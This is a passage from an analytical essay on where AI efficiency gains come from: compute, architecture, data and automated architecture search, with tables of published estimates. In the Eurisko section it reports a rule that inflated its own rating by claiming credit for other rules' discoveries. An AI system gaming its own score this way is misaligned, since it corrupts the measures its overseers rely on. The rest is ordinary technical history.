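One explanation for the discrepancy is that some changes pay off only with a lot of compute. Sanderson and colleagues call these compute-dependent and include the transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention among them. They class layer normalisation and rotary encoding as compute-independent, meaning that the benefit should be similar at every scale. They tested some of these techniques on two versions of GPT-2:

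| Technique | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention computes ordinary attention with fewer trips to the chip's slower memory, so it saves time but hardly any arithmetic.

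A gain below 1 means that the technique made training less efficient. The two compute-dependent techniques improved with size, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, but neither beat the baseline, even in the larger model. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run lasted only 50,000 steps, while the larger model would need about 600,000 to finish training. The experiment is better evidence that small tests can overstate or understate a technique's gain than that the techniques fall neatly into two classes.

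Sanderson and colleagues' measure also covers only training. The main purpose of multi-query attention is to make a trained model run faster, and in the original 2019 tests it sped up the decoder about twelvefold.

### A lead that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested scale dependence more thoroughly, using transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

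The scaling curves of the two transformers are therefore nearly parallel. If the fits held over a million-fold increase in compute, the modern transformer's lead over the retro one would grow by a factor of about 1.8, while its lead over the LSTM would grow by a factor of about 48. Changing the optimizer from AdamW to plain gradient descent also made little difference to the slope. Of the changes tested at several scales, only the move from the LSTM to the transformer clearly changed the slope.

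Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's lead over the LSTM at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
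| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The better balance came from the Chinchilla work of 2022, which found that weights and data should grow at about the same rate. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended using most additional compute for more weights. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give 41 billion weights and 40 billion tokens under the old rule, and 5 billion weights and 320 billion tokens under the new one. The old split needs about 3.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

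This gain also grows with the training budget, because the two rules diverge as budgets increase. Ho and colleagues had calculated a similar gain of 2 to 4 times for the largest models of their day. The number of weights is part of a model's design, but the new rule changed no computation or connection inside the transformer, so it makes more sense to count it as a training method. Nobody knows how many developers followed the old rule, so the gain in practice may have been smaller.

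The transformer's 72 per cent depends on a very long extrapolation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Even the harder target in the experiments, a loss of 4.4, requires a probability of only about 1 in 80 for the right token, far worse than the 1 in 27 that the NanoGPT speedrun requires. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent moved the total gain from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. An earlier version of their paper, which extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, gave more than 20,000. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts, because the transformer and the better balance remained the largest contributors throughout these checks.

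The measured gain also depends on which LSTM is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain one-layer LSTM because a second layer made it worse at these sizes. They acknowledge that more tuning might improve how LSTMs scale, since researchers spent years learning to scale transformers. The adapted LSTM that Danieli and colleagues built at Apple did slightly better than a transformer at about 7 billion weights. That would be very surprising if recurrence itself made a model several hundred times less efficient. More likely, much of the transformer's advantage over a plain LSTM comes from other parts of the design, such as the stack of residual layers and feed-forward blocks, which Danieli and colleagues also used. The gain would then still come from architecture, but less of it would be due to attention.

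If the slopes do differ, a yearly rate of progress can be misleading. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the transformer's lead over the LSTM would have kept growing even if nobody had invented anything after 2017. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 per cent a year, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, so by that comparison the yearly rate of progress is zero.

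### Why estimates of the yearly rate run from 2 to 60

Most newer estimates of the yearly rate are higher than Ho and colleagues' threefold. Two appeared in December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, estimated the rate from test scores. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gave a much higher figure. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works.

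| Source | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed gain over LSTMs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute for a given ability, among the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | The same, among the most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
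| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a test score, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |

The ranges are not all of the same kind. The range for Gundlach and colleagues is their 485 to 35,860 converted into yearly rates. The range for MIRI goes with Scher's overall guess of 20. Epoch AI also reports that updated data widened Ho and colleagues' interval to between 1.5 and 64.

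Part of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text before any further training (post-training). The higher estimates use tests of mathematics, programming and other skills, and post-training also improves models' scores on these tests. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times the compute. Developers also choose training data that resembles the tests. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study, both attribute more of the gain to data than to changes to the model.

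Another reason is that the conversion from ability to compute magnifies small errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, so that a model's expected score depends on the difference between its ability and the test's difficulty. It then assumes that

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k was 0.168. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But k came from only twelve models, four in each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. With the LLaMA 2 models alone, k is 0.20 and the yearly gain about 4. With LLaMA 3.1, k is 0.12 and the gain about 20. The calculation also assumes that k is the same for all algorithms, which rules out differences in slope like those Gundlach and colleagues measured.

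The MIRI figure is higher mainly because it measures how quickly later developers catch up. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of tests, Scher found the models that set a new low in the compute needed to reach it, and drew a line through them. Reaching a score is easier for later developers than for the first, because they know it is possible and can train on the first model's output. In one early example of such copying, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. The figure is therefore a much better guide to how quickly a capability might spread to smaller developers than to how quickly better algorithms improve the best models.

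Scher's estimate is 16 or 60 depending on how he averages the results for different scores. The median is 16, and a weighted average of the logarithms gives 57, which he rounds to 60. In the full version of the post, most scores give rates between about 9 and 70 a year, but a score of 45 gives almost 30,000. Without that score, the weighted average would be about 25.

The line for that score begins with Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute by Scher's estimates, and he agrees that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. The line is still steep without Grok 3. The method also picks the model that used the least compute at each level, so models whose compute he has underestimated tend to set the trend, and the median is the safer summary.

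Estimates based on a fixed target have a related weakness, because they depend on how hard the target is. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early designs can reach it with a little more compute. A hard target makes almost all the improvement seem to come from algorithms, because early designs might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it, if they could reach it at all.

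The lower estimates have problems too, because Ho and colleagues' method ignores differences in the quality of developers' algorithms and data within a given year. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Epoch AI concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that put the halving time at 8, 6 and 7½ months. But the 8 months refers to the compute needed for training, while the 7½ months is based on the price of running trained models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

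Together, the estimates make it plausible that training as a whole becomes several times as efficient each year, but very little of that gain can come from new architectures. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs are far too similar to explain a gain that large.

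### The transformer's share

Ho and colleagues attribute about 20 per cent of the algorithmic gains to the transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent, measured on a log scale. The shares differ mainly because Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold and Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 352-fold. Their total gains, 22,000-fold and 3,360-fold, matter less. Swapping the two transformer estimates while keeping each total would change the share to 59 per cent for Ho and colleagues and 24 per cent for Gundlach and colleagues.

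Both shares leave out the growth of compute. If compute grew a million-fold, the transformer contributed about 8 per cent of the combined growth in compute and efficiency by Ho and colleagues' figures, and about 27 per cent by Gundlach and colleagues'. Ho and colleagues also attribute 79 per cent of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to a larger model and 21 per cent to better algorithms. Between that transformer and GPT-3, they attribute only 7 per cent to algorithms.

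If the transformer's gain depends on scale, no exact share of the efficiency gain can be assigned to architecture. The factor of 352 appears only at 2023 compute levels, so the same improvement could be credited to the architecture or to the spending on chips. A developer who stayed at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have gained only a factor of about 8 from the transformer and the later changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

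The measurements support the veterans' low opinion of most new designs. The typical change improves efficiency by less than a factor of two, and by less still when combined with other changes. But the transformer was also a rearrangement of old ideas, and it may have improved efficiency more than all the other changes combined. A small-scale test would have shown only a fraction of that gain.

Mixture of experts might be a second exception, but its value is disputed. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it improves efficiency by a factor of 7 to 11. The 11 comes from dividing the chip hours used to train Meta's LLaMA 3.1 by those used to train DeepSeek-V3, but the two models also differ in their data, chips and other parts of the design. The 7 comes from a more careful comparison by Google at equal computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several other studies and settled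 on a factor of 2 at most. They did not test it themselves because the routing is hard to get working in very small models. They also note that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might make the gain grow with scale.

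## Data and learned knowledge as the source of progress

Most changes to the transformer have added too little to explain how fast models have improved, so some researchers credit the data instead. Douglas Lenat came to an early form of this view after two of his programs stopped making discoveries. In 2011, Hanson cited the lesson Lenat drew from one of them, Eurisko.

The first was the Automated Mathematician, Lenat's 1976 thesis project. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb, such as one for generalising any idea that had very few examples. From these it reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. After that it stopped producing interesting results. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about 24 rules and that each rule contributed to about 24 discoveries, so the program would make about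 as many discoveries as it had rules.

Eurisko, the second program, could also invent new rules. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller. It won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles, against opponents who typically had about 20 large ships. It won again in 1982 after the tournament's rules were changed. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit, since he had removed the program's bad rules every morning. One such rule had reached nearly the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of other rules' successes. Like the first program, Eurisko eventually stopped making new discoveries.

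Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little. He thought people avoid getting stuck by drawing analogies from a huge stock of ordinary knowledge, as when a doctor treats an infection like an invasion. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha described the program around such knowledge as "just scaffolding".

But Lenat's experiments had also shown that a program's design matters. The Automated Mathematician stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language close to mathematics, so a small change to one concept often produced another sensible concept. Similar changes to rules of thumb nearly always produced nonsense, and Lenat had to design a new language before Eurisko could invent rules.

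### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to supply the missing knowledge by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, gave the reasoning as "the more we know, the more we can learn". Once staff had entered enough common sense, the program was supposed to understand ordinary text and learn the rest by reading. After a person-century of work, Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, counted about a million handwritten assertions, including that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. He expected the program to start learning from text around then.

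Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Lenat had been wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson defended the project and found Lenat's theory plausible. Hanson also expected AIs that could use Cyc's database to arrive well before AIs that could use random human writings, but the AIs that could use human writings came first.

Cyc did have some success. In a mailing-list post, Hanson (2001) quoted an article about a 1998 Pentagon test in which Cyc outscored a dozen other systems combined, though that result came from Lenat's company. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the firm Lucid was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. But Cyc never began to read and learn by itself, as Lenat had planned it would. Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and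 $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

Learned content had an advantage in quantity. GPT-3 trained on about 10,000 tokens for every rule in Cyc, and nobody had to write that text specially. Lenat had doubted that text could teach common sense, because writers leave out what every reader knows. He gave the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", in which "they" means the police, but would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". Lenat wrote that statistics could not resolve such questions. In 2020 GPT-3 answered almost 90 per cent of a standard set of similar puzzles correctly, though OpenAI found nearly half of them in the model's training text. Unstated knowledge still affects which words people write, so a model can learn some of it by predicting those words.

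Training also solved the problem of setting huge quantities of numbers, which Cyc's staff had failed to do by hand. They at first gave each assertion a numerical certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They switched to assertions that were true by default, and the program weighed arguments for and against them. Backpropagation instead adjusts billions of numbers together to reduce a single measure of error.

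The scaffolding was also hard to build. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that reasoning is far too slow in a logic that can express anything English can. Cyc got around this with more than 1,000 specialised reasoning programs.

Lenat was right that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, "wholeheartedly" agrees with this. Lenat was probably also right that knowledge makes further learning easier, since a language model trained on web text can pick up a new task from a few examples. He was wrong to think that people had to write the first stock of knowledge by hand. His low opinion of design also seems mistaken, because by the late 1990s the web had far more text than Cyc's staff could ever write, but nobody yet had a neural network and computers that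 could learn much from it.

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining language models with explicit knowledge like Cyc's, so that a system could show each step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. That remains a reasonable aim, but it gives handwritten knowledge a much smaller role than Lenat planned for it in 1984.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from seventy years of AI research. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but then holds the systems back, until a general method that can use much more computation overtakes them. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract,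 and deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation.

Cyc would fit Sutton's list well, yet Sutton and Lenat agree that the contents of minds are complex. Sutton calls them "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks researchers should stop looking for simple theories of space or objects. Lenat's team had also given up on such theories and wrote many small, partial ones instead. The two men disagree about who should supply the content. Sutton wants systems that can discover things for themselves, not ones that "contain what we have discovered".

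Language models fit only part of Sutton's lesson. They learn by a general method that uses enormous amounts of computation, but much of what they learn is knowledge that people had already discovered and written down. In his history, Sutton mentions huge training sets only once, in connection with speech, and otherwise credits computation.

Architecture still matters in Sutton's argument. He recommends methods that keep improving as computation grows, and the different scaling curves of the LSTM and the transformer suggest that whether a method does so can depend on its design. Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*, which describes a fashion for putting massive computer power into learning networks instead of designing structures specialised for a task. Convolutional networks do both, because they learn from data and their designers built in the knowledge that an object stays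 the same when it moves across a picture.

### Which ingredient came last?

In a 2016 essay published by Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross tried to separate the role of data from that of algorithms. For each of six well-known advances, he worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time.

| Year | Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Human-level speech recognition | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
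| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| 2005 | Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under a year |
| 2011 | IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, mostly reference works and books, 1 year |
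| 2014 | GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| 2015 | DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games at human level | Q-learning, 23 years | More than 50 Atari games, 2 years |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average and the datasets less than 3. Wissner-Gross inferred that datasets might have been the limiting factor.

The long average delay for algorithms proves little. An advance that needs several ingredients can't happen until the last one appears, so the last one always has the shortest delay. Suppose an algorithm and a dataset each appear at a random moment within the same 30 years, and the advance follows as soon as both exist. The later ingredient then has no delay, and the earlier one has an average delay of 10 years, regardless of which one is the dataset.

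The stronger evidence is that the dataset came later in all six cases. If algorithms and datasets were equally likely to come last, that would happen only once in 64 times. But Wissner-Gross traced each algorithm back to an early ancestor, even though the winning system used a newer variant, while in at least two cases he dated the data by its latest collection or update. Wikipedia was ten years old when Watson won, but he counted the copy Watson used as one year old. If he had dated algorithms by their latest version too, GoogLeNet's would have been new in 2014, since GoogLeNet was a new convolutional design.

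AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins with great accuracy in 2020, drew on a data archive much older than the design it adapted. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of known protein structures that opened in 1971, while the attention-based design dated from 2017.

The table also leaves out hardware. Sutton credits Deep Blue's victory to massive search on special hardware, and IBM had designed new chips for the 1997 match, so hardware is more likely than the six-year-old collection of games to have been the last ingredient. The speech case is also doubtful, because it was as late as 2016 that Microsoft researchers announced their system had matched human transcribers on recorded conversations.

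Wissner-Gross suggested that existing algorithms might already be enough to pass school exams or the Turing test, given the right training data. The models that later passed many such exams were transformers, an architecture published the year after his essay. Apple's experiments suggest that an adapted recurrent network might have passed those exams too, but that design needed several later inventions.

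### Four breakthroughs and four kinds of data

Jack Morris makes a similar case for recent systems in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He counts four breakthroughs: the image network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, transformers, training on human preferences, and reasoning models. He argues that each one opened up a new source of data, and that the underlying methods dated from the 1990s or earlier.

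The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest succeeded because of both its design and its data. The runner-up had the same training images but made far more errors, so the difference came from the network and its training. But the network had about 60 million weights, and if it had been trained on only a few thousand photographs, it would mostly have memorised them.

The case that data drove progress is weaker for transformers and web text. Google already had 1.8 trillion tokens in 2005, six times as many as GPT-3 trained on, and used them to count how often short sequences of words occurred. A system that relies on these counts can't relate a word to something several pages earlier, or apply what it has seen in one sentence to a differently worded one. Web text became far more useful once researchers had large neural networks that could learn from it.

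Morris replies that if nobody had invented the transformer, LSTMs or state-space models might have done the same job. His evidence is a state-space model that performed about as well as a BERT-like transformer trained on the same data. That supports his view that the transformer was replaceable, although the researchers spent about a year trying hundreds of changes before their model matched it. He goes too far when he infers that the dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it, because similar performance from two designs doesn't show that either has reached such a limit.

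For human preferences, the new data was essential. Morris traces the method to OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons in 2017. A comparison says which of two answers is better, so a model can't simply imitate it. The usual solution is to train a second network that gives each answer a score r, so that

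probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.88. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this way of ranking things from paired comparisons in 1952. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well. In 2023 researchers found that training directly on the comparisons could replace both the scoring network and the reinforcement learning. Both methods leave the language model's architecture unchanged.

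### Answers that a program can check

Reasoning models are the hardest of the four cases to classify. A developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or code with tests. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. DeepSeek's method for R1 divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards and weights each attempt by the result, 1.73 for the right ones and −0.58 for the wrong ones.

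Morris treats the checking programs as a new source of data, but the breakthrough can also be seen as a change of training method. The model learns from text it generates itself, and checking whether an answer is right adds at most one bit of information per attempt. Many of the problems were not new either. OpenAI published 8,500 school mathematics problems with worked answers in 2021, three years before its first reasoning model.

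Millidge points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the method needed a model that already succeeded some of the time. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has an 81 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.16 per cent. Earlier training on text had raised the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. This need for some initial success resembles Lenat's idea that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows".

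The breakthrough is therefore best described as a training method that became useful because of knowledge learned from data. Later progress may depend more on new data, because the method needs a steady supply of tasks. Developers now pay for detailed copies of websites and computer systems for training models.

### What better data is worth

Millidge wants forecasters to divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, because the usual division into compute and algorithms hides the contribution of data. His main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 with a nearly identical architecture. He thinks the main reason is that Qwen3's data resembles the tasks used to test models. However, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. At similar model sizes, that takes about 18 times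 as much compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better data. Millidge calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a very similar experiment. The experimenters combined each of seven published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with each of seven public text collections from the same years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections ranged from web pages that Reddit users had recommended to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program trained to pick pages that improve a model. The experimenters trained each model with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored it on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

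| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | About 15 | 1.57 |

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two separate gains. The gains overlap a good deal, since independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to 44, but the combined gain was only about 15. The experimenters call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. That may be true of the scores, but the gains in compute clearly don't multiply.

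The experiment supports Millidge for small models of this period, but it is a poor test of architecture as a whole. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the change from recurrent networks. The newer recipes also include better optimizers and learning-rate schedules, so architecture contributed less than the full 3.7. On the other hand, the experimenters think many design changes, including mixture of experts and sparse attention, were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, which they couldn't test with small models.

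Filtering training data may help less as models grow, because larger models have more capacity to absorb useless text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times, which works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

How good a dataset appears also depends partly on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, did much worse in the experiment than the older Reddit-based collection. But the tests mostly used ordinary English prose, and a test of programming might have favoured the Pile.

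This makes it hard to apply the result to every estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, which practice exam questions would do little to improve. Better data more plausibly explains the faster gains that researchers find on tests of skill. Epoch AI thinks better data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent algorithms do, because models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. But Epoch isn't convinced that better data is enough to account for the measured progress, since some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on another model's output still found very fast progress.

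Synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, makes it even harder to separate progress in data from progress in algorithms. Some forecasters count it as algorithmic progress because better programs produce it. Developers also buy a great deal of data written by people. According to Millidge, they pay doctors and other specialists to write questions and examples of expert reasoning. He compares this to the expert systems of the 1980s, with examples in place of rules. He put the 2025 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, at around $1 billion each, about five times what Cyc cost over forty years.

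## Computers that search for new architectures

If new architectures are mostly combinations of known parts, a computer can search for them by trying combinations. Programs that do this all work in the same basic way. A person supplies a set of parts, such as layer types, filter sizes or arithmetic operations. The program then repeatedly combines some of the parts into a design according to a rule, trains a small model with that design, scores it, and uses the score to decide which designs to try next.

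The results depend heavily on which parts the program can combine and how it tests the designs. It can't produce a design that can't be built from those parts, and a test on small models may select designs that help only small models.

### The first searches

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a recurrent network, the controller, to propose other networks. For each layer of an image network, the controller chose the height and width of the filters from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 possibilities per layer and about 10²⁷ for a network of 15 layers, without counting shortcuts between layers. The program trained each proposed network on small photographs and turned its accuracy into a reward R. It then changed the controller's weights in proportion to

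(R − b) × gradient of log P

where P is the probability that the controller gave to the design and b is a running average of earlier rewards. Designs that beat the average became more likely, much as right answers do when developers train reasoning models.

The search tried 12,800 networks, and the best one misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test photographs. A similar network designed by humans misclassified 3.74 per cent, though a later version of it reached 3.46. The search used 800 graphics chips for three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018).

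Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent network to predict text. The winning design lost to a well-tuned LSTM in the later comparison by Melis and colleagues. It was also partly based on the LSTM, because Zoph and Le had included an LSTM-style memory cell in the set of parts.

In 2019 another Google team used evolutionary search to modify the transformer. This method keeps a population of designs, copies the better ones with random changes and discards others. The resulting Evolved Transformer ran convolution and attention side by side, as *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) describes. It scored 28.4 BLEU in translation into German, compared with 27.3 for the standard base model, according to *AutoTrans* (2020). The search used 200 of Google's own AI chips and cost up to $150,000, according to *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021).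 That paper presents a search that cost about $1,250 and did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much the clever rules for proposing designs contributed. They replaced the rules with random choice and stopped unpromising training runs early. Their best network for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 56.4, while ENAS, a leading search method, had reported 56.3. On the small photographs, random search had an error of 2.85 per cent, compared with 2.89 per cent for ENAS. Another method, DARTS, beat this baseline, but a random search in which all the designs shared one set of weights roughly matched DARTS. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers on architecture search and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

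Random choice works this well only if many of the possible designs are good. Almost any sensible combination performed well because people had chosen the parts so carefully, so those people deserve much of the credit.

### Starting from arithmetic

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, took away the ready-made layers. Their programs could use 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The operations did not include derivatives or any concept from machine learning. Each candidate was a short program with three functions, all of which started empty. Setup prepared the memory, Predict produced an answer, and Learn changed the memory after receiving the right answer.

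At each step, the search picked a few programs at random, copied the best one, made one random change to the copy and removed the oldest program from the population. The change might insert or delete an instruction, rewrite a whole function or alter a constant. The tests were so small that one processor core could try 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second.

Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. For data that follow a straight-line rule, only about one random program in 10 million did better than ordinary linear regression, even after Real and colleagues had fixed the programs' length and allowed only the necessary operations. Evolution found such programs five times as often. For data produced by a small neural network, random search found nothing, but evolution rediscovered both the network and a way to train it:

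prediction = u · max(0, Mx)

change in M = η e (u ⊙ s) xᵀ

Here x is the input, M and u are the two layers of weights, e is the error and η is the step size. The list s has a 1 for every unit that is switched on and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The program's correction for M is exactly the one backpropagation gives, but its correction for u is only approximate, because it used s where it should have used the units' outputs. The search needed many different tasks, because with a single task it stored the right weights as constants.

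For that experiment, Real and colleagues had allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs. They then allowed nearly all the operations on their list and searched for programs that could tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and trucks. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network. The best program was right 84.1 per cent of the time on the final test, compared with 82.2 per cent for the two-layer network after tuning that used as much computation. This program added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs with each other, rescaled its corrections to a fixed length and made its final predictions with the sum of all its past weights. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques. Summing the weights, for example, gives the same classifications as the "averaged perceptron" of 2002.

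The search also adapted to its circumstances. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, which resembles dropout, while none of 30 runs with 800 examples did. When training had to be short, all 30 runs made the learning rate shrink over time, compared with 3 of 30 when it could be longer. With ten kinds of photograph instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average of the weights. Real and colleagues couldn't explain this last technique, which may be the least familiar in the paper.

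AutoML-Zero shows how much the lore Hanson reported depends on the size of the parts. If the parts are addition and multiplication, every architecture is a rearrangement and the claim is trivial. The claim is interesting only for larger parts, such as attention or a memory gate, and these were inventions when someone first built them from arithmetic.

AutoML-Zero's list of parts was still restrictive. Its programs couldn't represent convolution, and they couldn't normalise across a batch because they processed one example at a time. They also had no loops, so the evolutionary search would have had to find each layer of a deep network separately.

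*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar search to full-sized language models. The parts were again basic operations, which did not include attention. But 78 per cent of random programs as long as a transformer failed within five minutes of training, so the researchers filled the first population with copies of the transformer and let evolution change those.

The search tried about 25,000 candidates, and two changes accounted for most of the gain. One squared the function max(0, x) in the feed-forward block. The other added a small convolution over three neighbouring tokens to every query, key and value. Both changes closely resemble existing techniques. For example, a gated block called ReGLU multiplies Ux by max(0, Vx). If U and V are the same matrix, the product is max(0, Ux)², which is the squared function. The evolutionary search also kept some useless changes, such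 as multiplying a list of numbers by −1.12.

A much wider feed-forward block improved results dramatically at about 35 million weights, but So and colleagues dropped it because it helped less in larger models. The two main changes held up better. At 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched a standard transformer's performance using a third of the compute.

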